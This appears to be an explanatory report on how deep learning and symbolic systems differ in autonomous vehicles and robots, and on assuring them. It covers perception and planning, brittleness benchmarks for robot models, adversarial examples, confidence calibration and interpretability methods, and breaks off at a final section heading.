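# Deep learning, symbolic systems and the assurance of autonomous vehicles and robots

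## What are deep learning and symbolic systems, and what does it mean to assure a machine that uses them?

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings and act without a person directing each movement. Their software draws on two traditions of artificial intelligence. Deep learning produces neural networks, which are very large formulas whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data. Symbolic systems use explicit rules, logic or search over a model written in terms people can read, such as "lane", "cone" or "closed". Most current machines use both. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that such a machine is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The evidence differs between the two traditions because an engineer can check a rule by reading it but cannot check a table of weights that way.

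### One second of driving

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and a slanting row of cones closes that lane 60 metres ahead. The car will cover a quarter of that distance in the next second. In the traditional design, its software runs several times within that second through a fixed chain of steps, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

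Sensors produce only numbers. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says that lidar (ranging by laser) captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures the speed of objects and can detect them through rain, fog or dust. At this stage the software has points and pixels, but nothing yet that represents a cone.

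Perception turns the numbers into objects. A trained network takes in the pixels and laser points and outputs boxes with labels and scores, such as "cone, 0.93, 60 metres ahead". In a symbolic system, a person has to write the rules for recognising a cone. The rules might discard the laser points that belong to the ground, group the remaining points that lie close together, and accept a group as a cone if its height, width and colour fall within set ranges. Such rules work on clean, upright cones in good light but fail on toppled or half-hidden ones, and every fix adds another rule.

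Prediction means estimating where anything that may move will go. If a van is coming up in the left lane, a trained network outputs several possible paths for it, each with a probability, based on recorded traffic. A hand-written predictor may predict only that the van will stay in its lane at its current speed.

Planning determines what the car will do. Autoware's *Planning component design*, the design document of a widely used open-source driving system, describes this step's inputs and outputs. The inputs are the map's lanes and traffic rules, the detected objects, the state of the traffic lights and the car's own motion. The output is a trajectory, typically ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second. The map holds only static information, so in this example it still shows the right lane as open even though cones block it. A symbolic planner tests candidate manoeuvres (brake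 to a stop, merge ahead of the van, merge behind it) against rules such as "keep out of a blocked lane" and picks the best-scoring one that passes. A trained planner maps the scene directly to a path, because its developers fitted it to recordings of people who merged when they met cones.

Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. This is usually done with classical feedback control, a formula that keeps adjusting the commands to reduce the gap between the planned position and the actual one. Deep learning and symbolic AI need not play much part.

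An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path or directly to control commands. But according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, such systems often keep an internal structure that resembles the steps in that chain, and "end-to-end" means that developers train all the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

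A real case similar to this example occurred on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. In a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed the events to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the chain above, that is a fault in planning, perception or both. Waymo did not state in the filing whether the faulty part was learned or hand-written.

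### How people make each kind

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats this layer after layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a right answer yᵢ. If the answer is a steering angle, a common measure of error over N examples is

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

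where f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output with weights w. The training program computes, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and by how much. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the vector of those slopes and η is a small step size. After very many such steps, the outputs come close to the right answers on the examples, without anyone having written a rule about cones. If the examples represent the road well, the outputs also come close on new inputs.

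ALVINN, a van that steered itself in 1989, used a small neural network. According to Kapse, the network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one feedback value. These inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 output units that indicated how sharply to turn. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 36,600 weights, while present-day driving networks have many millions.

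For a planner, the "right answer" is often what a human driver did, and training on such examples is called imitation learning. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write that imitation alone leaves a network weak in rare situations, because the recordings contain few or no examples of them. They describe reinforcement learning as a common next step, in which the network drives, mostly in simulation, and training strengthens behavior that earns reward, such as keeping wider safety margins.

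Road works show how much a network depends on its training examples. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents over 7,000 images of work zones in 18 US cities and tests two general-purpose detectors, which are networks meant to find any object that a user names. On work-zone objects, these scored 2.9 and 4.2 in average precision, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100. Detectors that the team trained on its own images scored about 30, which is far better but still well short of reliable. One collection of images also doesn't suit every place. Cones make up 68 per cent of the objects in the American data, partly because the team used a cone detector to find many of the images, but German road works rarely use cones. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study from Berlin, counts only 89 in its own recordings. Such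 a difference between the data used to train a network and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

A symbolic system starts from facts, rules and a model of what actions do. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, gives the example request "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". The facts are statements that are true or false, such as on(book, table) and holding(book). Each action has preconditions and effects. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach; afterwards, holding(book) is true and on(book, table) is false. A planner searches for a sequence in which each action establishes the preconditions of the next. Here, the robot approaches the table, picks up the book, approaches the sofa and places the book there. If the request grows to include a vase, the planner can reuse the same action descriptions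 without anyone writing a new procedure. However, people must supply all these descriptions, and the planner can reason only about what they contain.

### The same stop, written and learned

Autoware has a module dedicated to stopping for obstacles. It treats an object as an obstacle if the object's type is on a list and the object lies within a set sideways distance of the car's path, with further conditions for objects that are merely crossing. The module then places a stop point a set distance short of the obstacle and calculates the deceleration needed to stop there, v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the stop point. In the example, a stop point 5 metres short of the cones leaves the car 55 metres to stop, which requires about 2 m/s², an ordinary level of braking. If perception had reported the cones only at 20 metres, the car would have needed 7.5 m/s², close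 to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the required deceleration exceeds a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because its designers left emergencies to a separate braking function.

People can inspect every number in the rule, and the planner can report which obstacle caused a stop. The rule also shows how much a symbolic part depends on the stages before it. Detected objects sometimes briefly drop out of the list, so the programmers made the module keep the nearest obstacle for a set time after it disappears. They also extend the rule by hand. In June 2026 they added the labels ANIMAL and HAZARD, according to the change log in the software's ROS Index catalogue entry, *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*.

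A learned planner has no such module. Its training recordings include many drives in which people slowed for something in the road, and in similar scenes the network outputs a path along which the speed falls to zero. The tendency to stop is spread across the network's weights. A programmer can lengthen Autoware's stopping margin by a metre by editing one number, whereas the developers of a learned planner must change the examples or the reward, retrain, and then test whether any other behaviour has changed. But the learned planner may well stop for a sofa in the road even though nobody listed sofas as obstacles.

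### From hand-written rules to learned driving

ALVINN was an early case, and the vehicles of the 2000s, including those in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars in a mock town, still relied mostly on hand-written rules and detailed maps. After 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, developers began using trained networks for perception and generally kept rules for planning. Learned planning came next. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turn to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. They favour end-to-end designs and largely repeat Tesla's own account. Today's companies do not divide into those that use learning and those that write rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems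 are more similar than people think* argues that the common belief that Waymo still runs on hand-written rules is wrong, or at least that the contrast with Tesla is greatly exaggerated.

### The vocabulary of assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Many take a form that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 research workshop, calls assumption and guarantee. For example, if the car's perception reports every cone within 80 metres, correct to half a metre, then the planner must never bring the car within one metre of a cone. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, and formal verification does so by mathematical proof. Because this specification assumes that perception is accurate, an engineer could verify the planner without checking perception against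 real cones.

Validation means checking whether the specification and the system suit the real world and the real need. If perception overlooks cones in low sun, the proof's assumption is false, so the proof doesn't show that the vehicle is safe, even though its reasoning is sound. Quartey likewise notes that a robot's plan can satisfy a specification that misstates the instruction. For example, if two red books are on a table and the specification names the wrong one, the robot can follow the specification correctly and still deliver the wrong book.

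Assurance has to cover both questions. Developers often present it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Farrell and colleagues discuss the example of a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. A safety case for it might claim that after losing its signal the drone retraces its path and lands without striking anything. The evidence might be a hazard analysis, laboratory flights and simulations.

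Any such argument holds only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather, tasks) in which a system is meant to work. After the events of May 2026, Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving until it had new software, which in effect shrank their domain.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ slightly from those a system was built or trained for. Ghosh and colleagues took nearly all their work-zone pictures by day and in fair weather, so a detector trained on them would be brittle if its performance dropped sharply at dusk. Novelty is an object, event or rule of behaviour that neither the training data nor the written model contains. Work zones regularly produce novelty because they replace the normal traffic rules with temporary ones. In one sequence recorded by Ghosh and colleagues, a road worker holds up a STOP sign, then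 turns it to SLOW as a truck passes. A system with no information about what hand-held signs mean could detect the worker and the sign perfectly and still have no basis for moving off.

### The usual claim and what it runs together

Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned approaches as a compromise. They give the standard contrast, that symbolic approaches are "often" more transparent and straightforward to verify, while learned ones "typically" scale better to complex input. The cone example supports both claims, since anyone can check the arithmetic of the stop rule, but recognising cones in raw pixels takes ever more hand-written tests. This judgement came from the workshop, which brought together researchers in formal methods and software agents. Machine learning was not central in eight of its eleven case studies, so the participants' view of symbolic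 systems probably rests on more first-hand experience than their view of networks.

The claim also bundles together opacity, fragility and the lack of a specification, and these can come apart.

A system is opaque when nobody can tell by inspecting it why it produced a particular output. Trained networks are very opaque. Large collections of rules also become somewhat opaque as they grow, even when each rule is clear. In Autoware, for example, the modules for pedestrian crossings and obstacles can set different stopping points for the car, and a special parameter reconciles them. With enough such interactions, it takes work to trace the reason for a particular stop.

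How hard a component is to specify depends more on its task than on the method used to build it. No one has a precise, general statement of what it is to recognise a cone in an image, and Farrell and colleagues list perception among the things that existing specification languages fail to capture. A cone detector written entirely by hand would also lack a specification. A network that only holds a vehicle at a set speed is easy to specify, because the speed just has to stay within a band. Researchers do verify networks in such control roles against a model of the machine.

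Both deep learning and symbolic systems can be fragile, meaning they tend to fail when conditions change. The general-purpose detectors that scored under 5 on work-zone objects were trained networks. Nebot and Berrio Perez call rule-based driving "increasingly brittle", because city traffic keeps producing cases for which nobody has written a rule.

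## Why does a trained network fail in situations that people find ordinary?

A passing driver can easily recognise a motorcycle lying on the road after a crash. Cummings (2021) writes in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that a trained network may not recognise it, and may also fail on lane markings half covered by snow or a stop sign partly hidden by leaves. Such failures have several different causes, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

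### What training leaves open

Training lowers the average error over a set of examples. Suppose an engineer sorts those examples by situation, so that upright motorcycles form one group and fallen motorcycles another. If p_g is the share of examples in group g and L_g is the network's error on that group, the average error is

L = Σ p_g L_g

If one example in 100,000 shows a fallen motorcycle, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to the network's error rate, so these mistakes have almost no influence on the weights. If no example shows one, p_g is zero and the group drops out of the sum. The network still gives an answer for a fallen motorcycle, as it does for any input, but that answer comes from weights fitted to other scenes. The answer is often good, which is why a learned planner may stop for a sofa, but training does not guarantee that it will be.

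The same sum can describe distribution shift. On the road, the groups have different shares q_g, so the error becomes Σ q_g L_g. For example, a network might be wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 60 per cent of snowy ones. If snowy scenes make up a thousandth of the test images, the measured error is about 1.06 per cent. In a winter week when a fifth of the scenes are snowy, the network's error is 12.8 per cent.

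### Cues that only happen to work

Training strengthens a network's reliance on any cue that predicts the right answer in the examples, even if the cue has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) reports a clear case on a real robot arm. The paper tests vision-language-action models, large trained networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements.

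In one of four set-ups, people demonstrated rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, 16 times each. The object alone predicts the action in these demonstrations, so a network can fit them perfectly while ignoring the verb. The team then swapped the pairs and asked for the banana to be rotated. Averaged over all four set-ups, π0.5, a widely used model, scored 95.8 per cent on the trained pairs and 38.2 per cent on the swapped ones. In most of the swapped trials, the arm went to the object named in the instruction but repeated the action that the demonstrations had paired with it. Asked to rotate the banana, for example, it would move the banana back. Each trial earned one point each for the right object, the right action and finishing the task, so a robot that made this mistake every time would score 33 per cent.

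Learning doesn't have to produce this shortcut. The team's own network receives the object and the action as separate inputs, and the software hides the detailed image features half the time during training, so the network can't choose an action from the object's appearance alone. This network scored 91.7 per cent on the swapped pairs. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because each model had only 48 swapped trials and the team designed the test around a weakness that its own network was meant to fix.

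### Equally accurate networks that differ elsewhere

Even without a misleading cue, the training examples rarely determine a single network. Suppose a detector scores an object as s = a·c + (1 − a)·h, where c is 1 for anything orange and h is 1 for anything cone-shaped, and both are otherwise 0. If every training object is either an orange cone or neither orange nor cone-shaped, every value of a between 0 and 1 gives perfect results on the training data. But a detector with a = 0.9 gives a white cone a score of 0.1 and rejects it, while a detector with a = 0.2 gives it 0.8 and accepts it. This problem is called underspecification. The data do not determine a, so its value depends on incidental factors such as the random starting weights.

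Robot models that succeed at nearly all familiar tasks can fail much more often when those tasks are altered. LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides thousands of altered versions of them, for example with the camera moved. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models on both. The models succeeded 96.5 to 98.1 per cent of the time on the original tasks, but only 70.7 to 85.3 per cent of the time on the altered ones, excluding changes of wording. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best score on the original tasks but came fifth on the altered ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.37. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but in this test a high score on familiar tasks was no sign of robustness.

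The six models also differ in design and training data, so this isn't strictly underspecification. But a buyer who had seen only the original scores would face the same problem. Wang and colleagues regard only three of their six runs as fully following the official procedure, and those three differ by 1.4 points on the original tasks and 14.6 on the altered ones.

### The worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. If x is an image, y its right label and ℓ the error on that one image, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

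max ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε keeps the change too faint for people to notice. An attacker can find a good approximate answer by applying the training method to the image instead of the weights. The attacker computes how the error changes with each pixel value, then shifts each value by ε in the direction that raises the error, which gives a total change of δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ).

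Such faint changes work because their effects add up over many input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a network's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001, an attacker can increase the score by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Changing each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 then shifts the score by 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 1.5, which is enough to overturn many decisions. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.004, nearly 400 times smaller. Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums over small changes.

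Cummings recounts that in 2017 Evtimov and colleagues made a vision network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting four black and white stickers on it. Others in the late 2010s changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel. She also cites 2018 work by Alcorn and colleagues on familiar objects in unexpected poses, the source of the fallen motorcycle example. Here the network fails without an attacker because the pose is rare in the training images.

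These experiments fooled networks that label images, which is easier than fooling a car. The attacker must find one fixed sticker pattern that raises the network's average error across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. A car also captures the sign in many successive frames and may have a map that lists it. The experiments show that the perception step is vulnerable, but they do not measure how likely a car would be to drive through the junction.

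Current robot models tolerate random damage to images much better than earlier ones did. With blur and similar noise added, OpenVLA, an early open model, succeeded on 15.2 per cent of the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks, while π0.5 reached 87.1 per cent in the runs by Wang and colleagues. Current models also handle familiar objects in unfamiliar positions better. When the test moved the target or added clutter, OpenVLA succeeded on 28.5 per cent of tasks and π0.5 on 86.5 per cent. Given the factor of 400 above, these gains against ordinary disturbances are little evidence of how the models would handle changes chosen by an attacker. Ruling out failures from such changes requires a proof, which is possible for some networks within a small ε.

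### Why a confidence score gives poor warning

A network that could tell when it was out of its depth would be much less dangerous. Most classifiers do attach a confidence to each answer, but it measures something else. The last layer produces a score z for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the labels are cone, pedestrian and car, and a sofa in the road produces the scores 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives "cone" 94 per cent. That figure means the sofa resembled a cone more than it resembled a pedestrian or a car. It doesn't indicate whether the sofa is any of the three.

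Calibration corrects a related fault. A network is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent are right. To measure this, engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. A common repair divides every score z by a constant that engineers fit on held-out examples. With a constant of 2, the sofa's 94 per cent becomes 74 per cent. This makes the confidence more honest on average, but only for inputs like the held-out ones.

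The robot results show how large the remaining error can be. GR00T-N1.7, a model from Nvidia, succeeded on 97.9 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks. If it had attached a confidence of 97.9 per cent to every attempt, it would have been perfectly calibrated on those tasks, with an ECE of zero. When the arm started from a different pose, the model succeeded 38.4 per cent of the time, so the same confidence would have been too high by nearly 60 percentage points. The confidence figure is hypothetical, because Wang and colleagues measured successes and not confidence, but any calibration based on the original tasks runs the same risk.

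Out-of-distribution detection is a more direct way to deal with objects like the sofa. The system computes a separate score for how unlike the training data an input is, for example from its distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of ordinary inputs, then count how many strange ones it also accepts. But for a vehicle processing ten images a second, rejecting the other 5 per cent of ordinary inputs would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, though in practice many would arrive in bursts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more strange inputs through.

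Unfamiliar inputs also aren't necessarily dangerous. A new tabletop texture looks different from the training data, yet π0.5 succeeded on 95.8 per cent of tasks with changed backgrounds. Conversely, when Tsagkas and colleagues asked for the banana to be rotated, the camera image, the banana and the instruction to rotate were all familiar. Only the pairing of the banana with that instruction was new, so a detector that checked images alone would have found nothing unusual.

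Detectors work better when engineers know what kind of anomaly to expect. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that their robot model kept handling objects even when the instruction did not fit the scene. They paired scenes with instructions from other tasks and used these mismatches to train a gate that stops the robot when it detects one. They report that the gate stopped the robot on exactly the mismatched instructions and did not reduce success on feasible ones. The result is good, but it covers one type of error, which the team had identified beforehand.

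### What happens when the camera moves

Robot manipulation offers some of the clearest measurements of brittleness, because a simulator lets researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same. Fei and colleagues tested ten models in this way, six of which succeeded on over 94 per cent of the original tasks. They varied seven factors. The success rates of three of the models, in per cent, were:

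| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Position or angle of the external camera | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

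A person doing the same task by remote control would hardly notice if the camera turned by a few degrees, but this is a fundamental change for a network that has learned to link points in the image directly to movements of the robot's hand. Unlike new lighting, which alters the colours but leaves every object at the same place in the image, moving the camera changes which point on the table each point in the image corresponds to.

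Tsagkas and colleagues isolated this effect, partly by accident. When they tested their own network in the simulator, they gave it the exact outline of each object in the image, so recognition could not fail. The network succeeded on 88.6 per cent of the original tasks but only 9.8 per cent of those with a moved camera, the lowest moved-camera score of the four models they compared. They attribute the drop to a learned mapping from image position to hand movement that holds only for the original camera position. They suggest using the camera's known calibration to convert each object's position into three-dimensional coordinates, which would mean programming this geometry explicitly instead of leaving the network to learn it.

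A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand and the test does not alter it. When the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with its wrist camera, while a version without one succeeded 16.8 per cent of the time. The wrist camera also explains some of the tolerance to changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view completely, three models still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time.

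Other apparent strengths turned out to be shortcuts. Rewording the instruction did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, so Fei and colleagues tried deleting it, and success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce where the training had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to keep fetching the original object. Several models coped well with added clutter but failed when the target was moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its original position. Combining two changes also reduced success more than their separate effects would predict.

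Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied conditions raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Its success rate from a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

### The scores a year later

The final benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks. Developers usually train only on the original demonstrations and then run each altered task once. By October 2026 the reported totals were well above those of the first models. The table lists the strongest released model in the 2025 comparison and four newer results: *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026), the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), and a version of the model ABot-M0 that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained for *RoboSeed*. Figures are success rates in per cent.

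| Result | Total | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, from Fei and colleagues | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 |
| ABot-M0, from Ma and colleagues | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |
| *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | 89.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 |

The paper's total for *ΔWAM* may be unreliable because it does not match the seven category scores. The paper defines the total as all successes divided by all attempts, but weighting those scores by the number of tasks in each category gives about 82.8 per cent. The same calculation reproduces the paper's total for π0.5 to within a tenth of a point.

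Most models still perform poorly when the camera moves or the starting pose changes. Across the six models that Wang and colleagues ran themselves, success averaged 58 per cent with a moved camera and 60 per cent with a changed starting pose, against 95 per cent with changed lighting. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7 per cent overall but only 58.1 per cent for the camera. *X-World* (2026) reports 76.5 per cent overall, which is higher than OpenVLA-OFT, mainly because it handles new starting poses far better. It does slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moves and 16 points worse with noise. If its developers' own figures hold up, the iFLYTEK model has largely closed both gaps. *ΔWAM* has closed only the pose gap. These weaknesses are therefore probably not permanent limits of learning.

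Some of the progress comes from giving the network better information about the task. The model in *StellaVLA* (2026) receives a structured demonstration along with the instruction, and scores 85.1 per cent overall. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar model without the demonstration when the camera changed, but only 0.1 points higher when the layout changed. The developers' explanation is that the steps of the task still apply when the view changes, but the positions in the demonstration no longer match once the objects have moved.

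Comparisons between these totals are rough, because the developers trained on different data and ran the tests differently. Even the same model can get very different scores. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 53.6 per cent overall and, from a rerun, at 69.4 per cent, with camera scores of 13.8 and 61.0 per cent. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of 1,506 of the tasks. Only about 240 of those would involve the camera, so chance alone could move that score by some 6 points either way. Training on the benchmark's own altered tasks raised *ZimaBlue*'s camera score from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent. A high score from a model trained in that way shows that the developers covered the camera changes in advance, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a change nobody had covered.

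The simulator may also understate some problems. Changed lighting barely affects π0.5 in simulation, but *ΔWAM* tested the model on a real two-armed robot that moved ingredients. π0.5's average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green. The exact drop is uncertain because each condition had three trials, run by the developers of a competing model. Newer tests cover a wider range of changes. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware set-up, including camera position and table height.

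### Does machine learning lack top-down reasoning?

Cummings argues that failures of this kind have a single explanation, which is that machine learning reasons only from the bottom up. In her view, it builds a picture of the world from sensor data but "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning, which uses knowledge and expectations to fill in what the sensors miss. A driver uses top-down reasoning to infer where a lane marking continues under snow.

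She connects this to four kinds of behaviour, each suited to greater uncertainty than the last. Keeping within a lane is a skill, stopping at a stop sign follows a rule, recognising the sign behind a branch takes knowledge, and sorting out several conflicting signs takes expertise. She argues that networks do well at skills, and that companies mistake this for readiness to drive. She doubts that more data will solve the problem, because every new sensor and every new condition requires collecting data again.

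The strong form of the claim no longer holds. Vision-language models, networks trained on large collections of images and text, bring general knowledge to a scene. Tsagkas and colleagues gave one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a picture of a cluttered table and a list of the actions their robot had learned. They asked for the table to be cleaned up, with the produce on the blue plate and the contents of the mug in the bowl. The model returned eight steps in a sensible order. It identified the banana, carrot and red pepper as produce, and chose to lift the mug by its handle before pouring. Nobody had trained it for this robot or this table. The paper presents this as an illustration and gives no success rate, but a system restricted to bottom-up pattern matching, as Cummings describes it, should not be able to do the task at all.

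Her remark that networks lack any sense of causality is also now harder to defend without qualification. *ΔWAM* uses a second network during training to predict how the scene would change if the robot moved slightly differently, and gives extra weight to the parts of the scene that respond. It reports that this raised average success from 79.0 to 87.8 per cent. The prediction covers only small variations on demonstrated movements, which may be why the model still fails when the camera or layout changes greatly.

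A narrower version of her argument still holds, namely that knowledge in one part of a network doesn't reliably control what the machine does. π0.5 is built on a vision-language model, and in most of the swapped trials it found the right object but then performed the wrong action. Wang and colleagues also reworded the LIBERO instructions without changing their meaning. All six models scored above 96 per cent with the original wording, but only between 51 and 82 per cent with the new wording. A person who understood the instructions would be unlikely to do so much worse when they were paraphrased.

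Her doubts about data are half right. Varied demonstrations nearly eliminated OpenVLA-OFT's trouble with moved cameras but did little for its trouble with starting poses. This difference wasn't obvious in advance, so a developer who plans to fix a weakness with more data has to test whether the fix worked.

In one of Cummings's examples, a driverless shuttle stayed where it was while a lorry slowly backed into it. She writes that the shuttle "had no rule set to reference", but a hand-written system can lack a rule just as a learned one can. The top-down reasoning her argument requires is more than having rules, so symbolic systems do not automatically have it.

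Her warning that a convincing demonstration is no substitute for testing is the part of the argument that has held up best. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed 98.1 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks, but only 40.2 per cent when the camera was moved.

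## Can anyone tell why a trained network made a decision?

*AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) uses the example of a driverless vehicle that fails to move off at a green light to explain the approach of the driverless-truck company Aurora. An assessor may want to know what the system perceived, which factors caused it to stay still, or what it will do at the next green light. A method for answering one of these questions often doesn't work for the others.

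To find the fault, engineers need to know what the system perceived and what kept the vehicle from moving. They have to work on perception if the software classified the light as red, and on prediction if it classified the light correctly but predicted that a crossing car would run its own red light. To show that a repair worked, they have to predict how the vehicle will behave at many lights, including untested ones. They do this mostly by testing, though knowing the cause helps them choose the tests. Assigning responsibility after a crash depends on cause in a strict sense, meaning whether the vehicle would have braked if one factor had been different. A record of what the system perceived isn't enough to determine this, because a planner may ignore a pedestrian whom perception detected correctly.

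### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the same slopes as an attacker building an adversarial example. If s is the network's score for "brake" and xᵢ is one pixel value, the map's brightness at that pixel is |∂s/∂xᵢ|.

Such a map describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose s = min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the car ahead shows its brake lights and b is 1 if the gap is closing fast. When both are 1, a slight change to either leaves s at 1. Both slopes are zero, so the map shows neither cue as important, even though removing both would cancel the braking.

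Some maps also look convincing whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change completely. Plain slope maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same because it mostly traces the edges in the image. An engineer could therefore see a crisp outline of a pedestrian in the map of a network that had learned nothing about pedestrians. Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it identifies the cause of a decision.

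### Reading a network's internal values

Engineers can use probing to find out what information a network holds. They record the internal values h for many scenes and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to them. A probe for red lights might estimate the probability of a red light as σ(v·h + b), where v and b are fitted and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. If the probe is right on new scenes, h contains information about the light's colour. As a control, engineers can fit the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the first probe's success is little evidence about the network.

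Even a sound probe does not show that the planner uses the information. Engineers can test that by shifting h along v until it encodes green instead of red, then checking whether the planned path changes.

Attention, the set of weights that determines how much each piece of output draws on each earlier piece of text or image, is also easy to overinterpret. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained general vision-language models to write out their reasoning about a driving scene and then a path. When one of these models produced the path, 27 per cent of its final layer's attention went to text describing the car's own speed, past motion and route, 19 per cent to the written reasoning and under 2 per cent to the images. But in the middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the text about the car, 21 per cent against 18, so attention alone could not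 show whether the reasoning affected the path.

Other driving networks produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, a research system from 2023, outputs tracked objects, a lane map and forecasts of other vehicles' motion as well as a path, and engineers can compare each of these with the recorded scene. However, the planner in such a network usually works from internal values that hold much more information than the intermediate outputs, so correct outputs don't guarantee that the planner used the information in them.

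The check is stronger when the next stage receives only the readable output. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) trained image networks that pass their answers to a symbolic program. In one task, the program counts how many of several handwritten digits are a 3 or a 4. A network that read every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3 would get every count right, and the mistake would be visible only in the digits it passed on. Richards and colleagues found that models with readable shortcuts could be as accurate as others but were more vulnerable to adversarial attack, so inspecting the symbols exposed a weakness that measuring accuracy did not.

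### How a driving model produces reasons and a path

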